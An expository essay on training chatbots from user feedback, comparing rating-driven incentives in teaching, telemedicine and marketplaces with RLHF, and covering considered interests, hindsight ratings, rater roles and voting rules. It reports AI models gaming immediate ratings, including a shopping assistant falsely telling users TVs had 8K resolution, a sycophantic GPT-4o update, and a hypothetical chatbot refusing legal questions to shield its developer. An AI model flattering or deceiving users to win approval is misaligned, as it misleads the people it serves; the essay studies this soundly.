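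This resembles the tutor's bonus. The students accurately rated what they could observe, favouring professors who helped them do well in the course they were taking, but they couldn't yet know how they would cope with aeronautical engineering a year or two later. The effects are small, though. A one-standard-deviation increase in professor quality, a typical gap between professors, changed a student's result by about 5% of a standard deviation. The negative relation between current and later results was not statistically significant in the main model, and a military academy with classes of 20 differs from most universities.

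Medicine offers a more direct test, because doctors can give patients something they want but don't need. Viruses cause most colds and bronchitis, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, examined 47,695 video consultations for these complaints in which the patient rated the clinician. Patients gave five stars after 97.7% of visits that ended with an antibiotic, 95.6% of those with some other prescription and 92.4% of those with none. After adjustment for differences between patients, clinicians and visits, the odds of five stars were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription.

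Kambam and colleagues doubted that such a gap means much when nearly everyone gets five stars. That may be right for a doctor deciding what to prescribe, but a training algorithm can amplify the gap. If the reward is the probability of five stars and two answers start out equally likely, a difference of 5.3 percentage points makes the better-rated answer 1.7 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1, and 14 times as likely at β = 0.02.

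Evidence that satisfied patients come to harm is weaker. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) followed 51,946 American adults. The quarter most satisfied with their doctors spent 9.1% more on prescription drugs the following year than the least satisfied quarter. In a subsample followed for nearly four years on average, their risk of death was 26% higher. But satisfaction was not randomly assigned, and people who rely heavily on their doctors may be both sicker and more grateful. The researchers adjusted for health in several ways, and the gap widened when they left out the sickest patients. In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (2019), several of them acknowledged that the earlier study had recorded few deaths and that critics thought it had adjusted too little for illness.

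Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, tied part of hospitals' pay to patient surveys, which included questions about how well staff had controlled patients' pain. Doctors complained of pressure to prescribe opioids. A study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How well did Medicare pay-for-performance work?* (2021) compared changes over time in similar groups and found that pain management was the only survey measure to improve in response to the payments. Hospitals seem to have responded where they could most easily affect the score.

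It is unclear whether Medicare's pain questions led doctors to prescribe more opioids. When Medicare removed the questions from its payment formula, it said there was "no empirical evidence" that they affected prescribing, according to Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017*. ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation, reported on a study of more than 31,000 surgical patients at 47 hospitals that found no association between pain scores and opioid prescribing. The scores were 69.5 in the lowest fifth for prescribing and 69.1 in the highest, according to HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won't affect HCAHPS scores*. The evidence that prescribing more opioids would have raised scores was therefore weaker than doctors' fears suggested.

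Online marketplaces have a different problem, because customers stop distinguishing between sellers. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that average ratings had risen substantially in five marketplaces. On one of them, where employers hire freelancers, the share of workers with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Some of the rise may reflect better work, but an earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, attributed at least 35–45% of it to employers applying lower standards. Employers disliked harming a worker's prospects, and each generous rating made an ordinary one look worse. Their private feedback was candid until the marketplace began making it public.

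Chatbot users have less reason to inflate ratings than people who rate freelancers, because a thumbs down doesn't put anyone's work at risk and other users don't see it. Side-by-side comparisons avoid inflation altogether, because the user has to choose one answer over the other. Freelancers' ratings are therefore the least useful of the human cases as a guide to chatbots. The studies of teaching and telemedicine are closer, because they concern customers who sincerely approve of something that may not serve them.

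### The company and the model

A professor or doctor who responds to ratings is a single producer, but a chatbot has two, the company and the model. The company gains from revenue and return visits, and its staff can anticipate what will bring in either. The model earns nothing, and its "reward" is only the score that training uses to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Training can therefore make a model more flattering even if the model has no representation of money or customers.

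The company's incentive reaches the model when staff choose what to score. In symbols, the company chooses weights w = (w₁, w₂, …) to maximise V(π_w), the value to the company of the model that results, while training finds

π_w = the model that maximises E[w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

V does not appear in the second expression, so what the company cares about can have an effect only through the scores r and the weights w, or through later decisions about which trained model to launch.

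Suppose a company depends on monthly subscriptions. Its A/B tests show that versions whose answers earn more hearts from users also keep more subscribers, so it gives hearts more weight in training. Answers that earn hearts then become more common. If users give hearts for compliments as well as for help, compliments become more common too, although nobody at the company decided that they should.

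The two incentives can also differ. A company that sells to law firms has a strong interest in accuracy, because clients will leave after an expensive mistake. If it trains on thumbs-up ratings anyway, because they are cheap and plentiful, its model may still agree with lawyers too readily. OpenAI acted against such a tendency in April 2025, when it withdrew a sycophantic update that its own process had let through. Conversely, a company that profits from long conversations might train only on the judgements of paid annotators, which would keep its wish for long conversations out of the reward. That wish could still influence which model it launches, if staff train ten versions and release the one that people use most.

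Penalties or competition may thus change what a company wants without changing how its reward model scores responses. A developer can also fix a faulty reward without changing how it makes money.

### What the same incentive gets right

A defender of user feedback can accept all of this and point out that the same incentive produces much of what people like about chatbots. Users can tell when an answer is slow, rude, padded or off the point, and a company that loses customers over these faults has good reason to fix them. The boss in Prendergast's model rewards agreement because he would otherwise get less effort. Similarly, a developer that ignored users' reactions would lose one of its best sources of information about what is wrong with its product.

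Ratings in human services carry such information. The introduction to *Validation of the person-centred coordinated care experience questionnaire (P3CEQ)* cites research across many diseases and settings that consistently associated better patient experiences with safer and more clinically effective care. Students at the Air Force Academy could tell fairly well who was helping them with calculus. Filippas and colleagues accept that many studies have found marketplace ratings effective, and argue only that rating inflation reduces this benefit over time.

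Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues more broadly that firms which rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the problem persists mainly in government, where it carries no market penalty. This argument works if the losses become visible. A firm whose engineers tell the boss that a weak bridge is strong will eventually find out. But when the customer wants agreement and never learns that it misled her, the yes-man may be the more profitable supplier.

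The most encouraging evidence for the defender comes from antibiotic prescribing, where it seems a producer can often win approval without giving in. *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care*, a review of trials, includes one in which 76.3% of patients in the intervention group were at least very satisfied, against 63.2% in the comparison group. Clinicians at the telemedicine practice prescribed antibiotics for colds almost 75% less often than published rates for telehealth, and still received five stars at 95% of visits overall. Ratings were slightly higher when consultations were longer and when clinicians prescribed cough medicines or nasal sprays. A chatbot might similarly keep users happy by patiently explaining why their landlord doesn't have to repaint.

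But those clinicians learned restraint from their practice, not from their ratings, which were still higher when they prescribed antibiotics. The practice had trained them in when to prescribe, given them guidelines and used role play to show them how to communicate with patients. It then learned from patients' approval whether clinicians were communicating well.

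## The case for users' considered interests

A developer that serves users' considered interests tries to give them what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, even when their ratings favour something else. For example, a patient with a cold might give her doctor five stars for prescribing an antibiotic, but she wants to get better and would probably not want the prescription if she knew it couldn't help. Defenders of this view agree with advocates of consumer sovereignty that the user is the right person to serve, but they doubt that a user's first reaction to an answer is good evidence of how to do so.

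### Six possible targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things people can mean when they want an AI to do "what the user wants." To see how they differ, suppose a man types "write my resignation letter" at one in the morning, after a row with his manager.

| Target | What the AI does | The resignation letter |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user literally tells it to do | It writes a letter, perhaps with no leaving date |
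| Expressed intentions | What he means | It writes a usable letter that gives the notice his contract requires |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows he prefers | It writes an angry letter, because he has always picked the angriest draft |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | It takes account of the bonus he would lose by leaving before June |
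| Interests | What is best for him, objectively speaking | It urges him to stay if the job is good for him, even if he would still choose to go |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as he or his society defines this | It leaves out a false accusation against a colleague |

Considered interests are closest to informed preferences, with time for reflection added. They differ from what Gabriel calls "interests" because the user has the final say on what they are. If the man would still resign after learning about the bonus and sleeping on it, then resigning is in his considered interests, even if a careers adviser would disagree.

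Gabriel sees little reason to give revealed preferences authority over what an AI does. Part of the trouble is inference, because many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour, and everyday behaviour shows little about what people would want in an emergency. But even a perfect record of people's preferences would, in his view, be a bad target:

- People prefer some things that harm them. They may not know the consequences, they may have an addiction, or they may give far too much weight to the present.
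- People have preferences about how others behave, and some of these are malicious.
- People adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that someone with a life of misfortune and little hope may come to accept deprivation more easily. A user who has never had good medical care may likewise be grateful for advice that other people would reject.

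Informing the user solves only part of the problem. As Gabriel points out, someone can be rational and fully informed and still want to hurt himself or somebody else. A developer also can't observe informed preferences directly, so it has to start from the choices it can see and needs a rule for deciding which ones to correct.

### Which choices to trust

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed such a rule in 2009, in work on how to judge people's welfare when their choices conflict. Their rule starts by accepting all of a person's choices. One option is better for her than another if she never picks the other when both are available. If her choice depends on something irrelevant, such as which option comes first on the list, her choices don't settle which is better. An analyst may then discard some of them, but disapproving of what she chose is not a sufficient reason.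 The analyst needs evidence about how she chose, for instance that she misread the options or misunderstood the facts.

Suppose a user prefers a flattering review of her business plan on Monday and a critical one on Thursday. If Monday's review exaggerated the size of her market and she believed it, a developer following the rule of disregarding preferences based on false beliefs would ignore Monday's choice and keep Thursday's. If both reviews were accurate and only her mood had changed, the developer would have no grounds for ignoring either choice. A thumbs up for a limerick would nearly always count, since there is little for the user to misunderstand. The rule is hard to apply to millions of ratings because a thumbs up doesn't record what the user misunderstood.

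Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that correcting preferences doesn't go far enough. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, which they see as more fundamental. Anyone who learns a reward function from a person's choices assumes that that person's preferences are complete, stable over time, and independent of context and other people. Tan and colleagues accept these assumptions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade values off on a single scale, but not for a general-purpose assistant. For example, a novelist may want harsh criticism when she is revising and encouragement when she is stuck, so the assistant has no single preference to match.

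Tan and colleagues propose that developers aim at the ideal of a good assistant instead, much as people judge a librarian or a solicitor by the standards of the job. Such a standard could explain why a good editor points out a plot hole, without anyone needing to predict what the novelist will think in a year. But it takes some authority away from the novelist, because Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate its standards. Their paper covers a lot of ground quickly, and they say that they don't offer a decisive argument for any one claim.

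### An impulsive self and a reflective self

People's choices can be a misleading guide to their interests even when they know what is good for them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who notices that a guest has nearly finished a bowl of crisps. The guest may love them and want more, or she may be hoping that someone will move the bowl. A well-meaning host who judges only by how much she eats will refill it in both cases. Similarly, the platform in their model aims only to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay, so the harm it does is not caused by a profit motive.

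The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self:

1. The user goes through one item after another. On a social network the items are posts, and with a chatbot they could be replies.
2. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while its interest lasts. After each item there is a probability q that it wants to continue. The user could have spent the time on something else worth W.
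3. The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability p an item hooks it, and the user moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.
4. When an item doesn't hook the impulsive self, the reflective self decides whether to stay.
5. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place. It knows how visits usually go, and stays away if the average visit isn't worth the time.

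A visit therefore has a part that the user wants, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and then a part that she doesn't want, which lasts p/(1 − p) items. In the unwanted part the reflective self gains nothing and loses W on every item. If she visits at all, the average length of a visit, T, and her average net benefit from it, S, are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

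Suppose that W = 1, and that the company starts with v = 2, q = 0.5 and p = 0. It can then change its product in several ways:

| Change to the product | p | q | v | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.67 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| More moreish and more valuable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
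| Much more moreish | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Three of these changes lengthen the average visit from two items to three. One halves the user's benefit and the other two raise it by half, but an A/B test that measures only the length of visits would score all three the same. If the company can change only moreishness and wants visits to be as long as possible, it will raise p to two-thirds. Visits then last four items and the user gains nothing from them. If p rises any further, she stops coming, so the company sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

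A chatbot that ends every reply with a tempting question has a higher p than one that stops when it has answered. This is bad for the user only if the extra replies aren't worth reading, as the row with higher v shows.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self is right, which limits what their model can explain. The patient who wants an antibiotic is mistaken rather than torn between two selves, and she would want it just as much after a week of reflection without new information. Asking people what they want when they are calmer may correct for impulse, but correcting for ignorance requires showing them what happened or what would probably happen.

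### What Twitter users said they wanted

Social media provide some of the best evidence on impulse, because platforms have long used people's behaviour to choose what to show them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had picked for each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that the person followed, which a chronological feed would show. Participants then saw both sets mixed and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

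Overall, participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than tweets in date order, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in date order. The algorithm's selection also contained 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the other political side. Yet trials at Twitter, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

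So for most tweets, behaviour was a fair guide to what these users said they wanted. It was a worse guide for political tweets, where anger can hold the attention of people who would rather not be angry. The differences were small, the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the data came from a single point in time.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked the same twenty or so tweets by what each participant said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, though the drop in partisanship came mainly from dropping tweets from the other side. It removed hostility towards the reader's own side but left hostility towards the other side about as common as before. The pool of tweets was small, and the engagement algorithm had selected half of it, so a larger pool might give a better result. Even so, what people say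 they want can be as one-sided as what they click on, and a survey answer is only weak evidence of what someone would endorse after reflection.

Unlike engagement on Twitter, a thumbs up for a chatbot's reply is a deliberate answer to a question. The audit is therefore stronger evidence against training on behaviour, such as whether a user replies within ten minutes, than against training on thumbs ratings.

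### Ratings with hindsight

For ignorance, the obvious remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied ratings that people give after learning the outcome. Their starting point is that much advice is valuable only for what happens when someone acts on it. Somebody who rates the advice straight away has to guess what will happen, and the advice itself influences the guess. Simplified, the two kinds of rating are

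immediate rating = E[U], using what the user believes after reading the answer

hindsight rating = E[U], using what actually follows, or a simulation of it

where E[U] is the expected value of the outcome to the user. A model can earn a higher immediate rating by improving the outcome or by making the user too optimistic about it, which is a form of feedback gaming. A hindsight rating removes the reward for optimism.

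Developers can't wait years to see how every answer turns out, so Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences. They trained small open models as shopping assistants. Only the assistant could see each product's features. A larger language model played the shopper, decided whether to buy, and then rated the assistant, either immediately or after learning more about what it had bought. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the actual value of the shopper's decisions fell. In one example, no television on sale had the 8K resolution the shopper required. The model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the model trained on later ratings told the shopper that none did.

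The researchers then tested the trained models with 200 people. Each participant received a product requirement, such as 8K resolution. They asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service out of five. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
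|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A decision scored 1 if the participant bought the cheapest suitable product, less than 1 if they bought a more expensive suitable one, 0 if they bought nothing, and −1 if they bought something unsuitable. Participants liked the two models about equally before they learned the outcome. A company that asked for ratings only at the end of the conversation could not have told which model was misleading its customers.

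Shopping is an easy case, though. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and the researchers told participants what requirements to shop for. The human study also tested models that had learned from simulated shoppers, so it doesn't show how well training on real people's delayed ratings would work. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulation can help even if it contains mistakes, because it doesn't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting it. That addresses deception but not error. If the simulation wrongly has landlords losing court cases over repainting, it will reward a chatbot for telling tenants that they would win.

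### Harm that users never notice

Hindsight helps only people who find out what went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, used automated classifiers on more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. It assessed the risk that a user would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement to the model, or let it make a personal decision, for instance by sending a partner a message that the model had written. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

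The results differed when the transcript showed signs that the harm had already happened. When users had acted on the model's words and the result went against their own values, the share of thumbs up was well below average. Some of these users wrote that they should have trusted their intuition. When users had adopted a false belief, the share was still above average. In a related set of conversations, most users who had acted on such beliefs kept believing them. A follow-up survey would probably have found these people satisfied too.

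Severe cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common kind, a severe risk of false belief, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. The ratings also can't show that users prefer harmful answers to better ones, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply.

### Other ways to measure considered interests

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that companies train at least one widely available version of their chatbots for users' long-term wellbeing. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest who is slow to reply, and the chatbot answers each time that the other person is probably just busy. No single answer is wrong, but after several weeks of them the user may have put off facing the truth, and rating each answer separately would not reveal this.

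They describe three kinds of training signal that might reflect users' considered interests, from least to most expensive. A developer could score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to see the other person's side. It could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. Or it could follow users over time and compare whole conversations by how much users later regretted them. The first two signals still depend on evidence that they predict outcomes that matter.

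Return visits are even easier to measure, since companies already record them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, which is a reason to trust return visits more than the length of a visit. But a return shows only that the user expects to gain something. In the example above, the user whose benefit fell from 2 to 1 kept coming back.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
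|---|---|---|
| Asking users whether they want more answers like this | Answers that hold their attention against their wishes | Mistakes they don't know about; their own prejudices |
| A follow-up rating days or weeks later | Consequences they have noticed | Errors they never discover; people who don't reply |
| A rating after simulated consequences | Foreseeable bad outcomes | Anything the simulation gets wrong |
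| Return visits | Whether users still find the product worth opening | How much better it could be; habit; lack of alternatives |
| Wellbeing questionnaires | Changes in how people's lives are going | Which changes the chatbot caused, unless there is a comparison group |

### What developers say they aim at

Leading companies now use the language of considered interests. When OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would improve on counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it would still miss mistakes that users never discover.

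The company's Model Spec goes further. When OpenAI introduced an earlier version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it wrote that models should help users make "their own best decisions", clarify their assumptions and give them critical feedback. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets an overall goal of models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. It also lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of three things needed to reach that goal, and acknowledges that the three can conflict. OpenAI's later explanation, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, includes respect for users' freedom among the Spec's purposes.

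In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It treats reliance on the model as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, a test that is close to the definition of a considered interest.

A company can hold these aims sincerely and still train its models on something else. OpenAI says that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. To check its promise about long-term satisfaction, an outsider would need to know how the company measures satisfaction and how much weight that measure has in training.

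### Objections and replies

Abba Lerner's teacher told him that he did not want what he had asked for, and she could have said that she was serving his considered interests. Critics worry that a chatbot trained for wellbeing would treat adults the same way, or at least lecture them. Anderson and colleagues reply that users should choose, and suggest three modes: a concierge that does what the user asks, a collaborator that thinks with her, and a coach that challenges her. In any mode, the chatbot would briefly explain why it disagreed, and the user could overrule it. They would leave coding, summarising and similar tasks to ordinary preference training. They concede that a company can still steer people through defaults and the names it gives the modes.

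Often a chatbot can avoid guessing at informed preferences by informing the user. It can tell the man with the resignation letter about his bonus, then write the letter if he still wants it. This respects his choice more than refusing would, and serves him better than writing the letter without comment. Informing the user works less well when he has asked not to hear something, or when the developer has to decide which of many relevant facts the chatbot should mention.

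Another objection is that nobody can measure considered interests well enough to train on them. Few people answer follow-up surveys, those who do may be unusual, and asking about their marriages or their health invites surveillance. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already train on substitutes such as engagement, which affect people's lives without anyone checking how, and that follow-ups can be voluntary and collect very little data. This is a good argument against engagement, but it doesn't make surveys more accurate. They suggest trying the surveys for evaluation first, which is a better use for a noisy measure. A few thousand follow-up answers may be far too few to teach a model what to write, yet enough to show that people who used a new version regret more of their decisions than people who used the old one.

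The most serious worry is that a company could pass off its own values as its users' considered interests. For example, a developer might make its chatbot refuse to discuss a legal dispute to protect the user from bad advice or to protect itself from a lawsuit, and it could claim to be acting for the user in either case. The user can't easily disprove that claim, because considered interests are hypothetical. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies disclose what each mode is trained to achieve and publish how often it agrees and disagrees with users. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would also help, because it would require a company that set aside users' choices to show how those users had been misled.

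A claim about what people would endorse is partly a prediction, so others can test it. If a company says that novelists will come to appreciate harsh reviews, someone, preferably from outside the company, can ask them a year later whether they do. But this test doesn't work if the user never discovers an answer's faults. In that case, only a person with the relevant knowledge can judge whether the answer served her interests.

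## The case for the developer's standards, trained raters or the wider public

Some questions about an answer should not be left to the user who receives it. She may not know whether a dose is safe, and she has no special right to decide what a chatbot tells other people about her neighbour. The developer, raters it has trained, or the wider public could settle such questions instead. The case for each depends on what a rating is supposed to contribute.

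### What a rater is for

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play. In extension, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at, and the designers can overrule a rater they think is wrong. In evidence, raters tell the designers something they did not know, either a fact (whether a dose is correct) or what a community thinks (whether it finds a word offensive). In authority, raters are entitled to decide because they represent the public, like a small legislature, and the designers should follow the raters' decisions even when the designers disagree.

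Each role calls for a different way of running the work:

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own ratings | A simple verdict, treating disagreement as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether raters agree with each other | A simple verdict is usually enough |
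| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither check fits, because disagreement is part of the finding | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither check fits, because the raters set the standard | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule with extra weight for minorities |

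Coyne finds extension, evidence and authority all represented in published work. InstructGPT is an example of extension, because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences as researchers, and they tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's approach in a 2022 paper was closer to evidence, because it let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not screen them for agreement. Coyne reads jury learning, a method also from 2022, as authority, because it lets a developer specify which groups should decide whether a comment is toxic, and in what proportions.

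A developer can't coherently want raters to act as independent representatives and also dismiss those who disagree with it, for example. Treating raters' judgments as both evidence and authority is more coherent. People obey juries partly because they tend to find the truth and partly because their members are drawn at random. Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises that experts or the public made a decision it made itself.

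He is writing about annotators whom a developer recruits, so applying his roles to users who rate their own chats is an inference. They fit none of the three neatly:

- Users don't extend the designers' judgement. They receive no guidelines and take no test, and most have never thought about what the company wants.
- A thumbs up is good evidence that an answer pleased the person who tapped it. It is weaker evidence that the answer is true, since nobody checked what she knows, and weaker evidence of what users in general like, since most of them may never tap anything.
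- A user can reasonably claim authority over her own chats. But once training carries her rating into other people's chats, she would have to represent those people too. Nobody drew her at random to do that.

If this is right, a company can't justify a chatbot's manner just by saying that its users chose it. The company can still treat their ratings as evidence of what pleased people, and weigh them against other evidence.

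### Written standards and trained raters

Guidelines make ratings more consistent, because two raters who follow the same rule should treat the same answer alike. Outsiders can also read a published rule and object to it, which they can't do with the unstated criteria behind users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A developer can also hire experts, such as pharmacists to grade answers about drug doses.

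Hired raters also have less reason than users to reward flattery. Someone who grades a stranger's chat about a business plan has no stake in the plan, so praising it does little to raise the model's score. A confident tone may still mislead her.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, wrote in May 2025 that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI had just explained how its sycophantic update to GPT-4o came about. "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong", Lowe added. He made the point in a brief public comment and offered no experiment to support it. His concern is a reason to keep user approval out of the reward until a developer can say what else it encourages, although guidelines can also have unforeseen effects.

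The 75% threshold has one such effect. An applicant who knows that agreeing with the researchers gets her the job has a reason to report what she thinks they think, like the employee in Prendergast's model of yes-men. This suits a developer that hires raters to apply its own judgment, but one that wants her independent opinion gets her guess at its own opinion instead.

Written standards can also reward flattery directly. Developers increasingly have a language model grade answers against written criteria. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that when such a grader turns values like supportiveness, empathy or social harmony into criteria, it can reward validating users, deferring to them and correcting them less. Standards that reward kindness therefore also need to reward telling people when they are wrong.

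Critics object that hired raters are unrepresentative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on the pooled labels of a group like InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors does not optimise society's preferences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites experiments in which changing the demographic mix of raters changed the trained model's behaviour, and earlier work in which majority voting among raters under-represented some social groups.

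How serious this is depends on the raters' role. Coyne says the complaint is misplaced if they extend the designers' judgement, because nobody claimed that they spoke for the public. If they give evidence about facts, variety matters more than proportion. A wheelchair user may notice that a travel itinerary is useless to her when 39 other raters do not, even if wheelchair users are not proportionately represented on the panel. Proportion matters if the developer wants to know what a community thinks, or wants its raters to have authority.

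The other charge is that written standards let a few people at a company control what millions read. Coyne calls this a risk of elitism and paternalism, but he also argues that a company, like a newspaper, has an interest in the voice of its own product, and that keeping control leaves the company to blame when something goes wrong. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) similarly makes whoever builds an application with RLHF responsible for saying whose preferences it includes and how they are weighted.

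These arguments are stronger for some questions than for others, so Coyne would split the work. The company could choose the chatbot's tone. People who know the subject would judge answers about doses, and a community would supply evidence about what it finds offensive. A representative public would decide whether the chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 American election or decline to discuss it. Each question would get its own raters and instructions. Someone would still have to decide how much each set of ratings counts when they conflict, and Coyne doesn't say who.

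### How pooling turns disagreement into a score

Whoever the raters are, ordinary RLHF combines their choices into a single score for each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score represents when raters want different things. They proved that it ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the 18th century. For an answer a,

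BC(a) = the average, over every alternative b, of the share of raters who prefer a to b

The reason is fairly simple. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted success against the alternatives matches its actual success, so that

BC(a) = the average, over every alternative b, of σ(r(a) − r(b))

The right-hand side increases with r(a), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited ratings and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer whatever score fits best, so in practice the match is approximate. Developers change the rule, perhaps without meaning to, when they replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's verdict before training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head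 majority votes they win.

Choosing a voting rule can mean choosing the winner. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
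| 2 | C | B | A |

Borda's rule gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. In head-to-head votes, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ranked pairs resolves this cycle by discarding the narrowest result, A over B, so B wins.

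Modern social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, began with Kenneth Arrow's 1951 proof that no rule avoids every such difficulty. Arrow showed that if a rule handles any set of individual rankings, always produces a consistent collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks A against B using only people's views of A and B, then one person's preferences dictate the result. Any other rule violates at least one of these four conditions. Borda violates the last, so an answer's rank can depend on which other answers raters saw.

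*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which half the users prefer one answer and half prefer another. Raising the share of a third answer in the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two, although nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem with near-duplicates. If a chatbot tends to produce many paraphrases of one answer and few of another, the scores can shift just because the paraphrases make up so much of the sample.

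Borda also favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Suppose, as Shirali and colleagues do, that a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones:

| Summary | Value to the first third | Value to the second third | Value to the last third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
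| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the highest Borda count even though it has the lowest average value. That tendency towards compromise might be welcome on a disputed political question, but it may explain some of the blandness in a comic poem.

The same mathematics applies when raters have different instructions instead of different tastes. Anthropic once released a set of ratings, half recording which answer was more helpful and half recording which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them with jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 3.7% of cases, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on both halves. But the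 harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging which answer was more helpful. When the researchers instead used the combined data to estimate a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the bottom of the range, the error rate on jailbreaks fell from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The result supports Coyne's advice to keep different questions apart, or at least to keep track of where they conflict.

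### When nine users in ten approve

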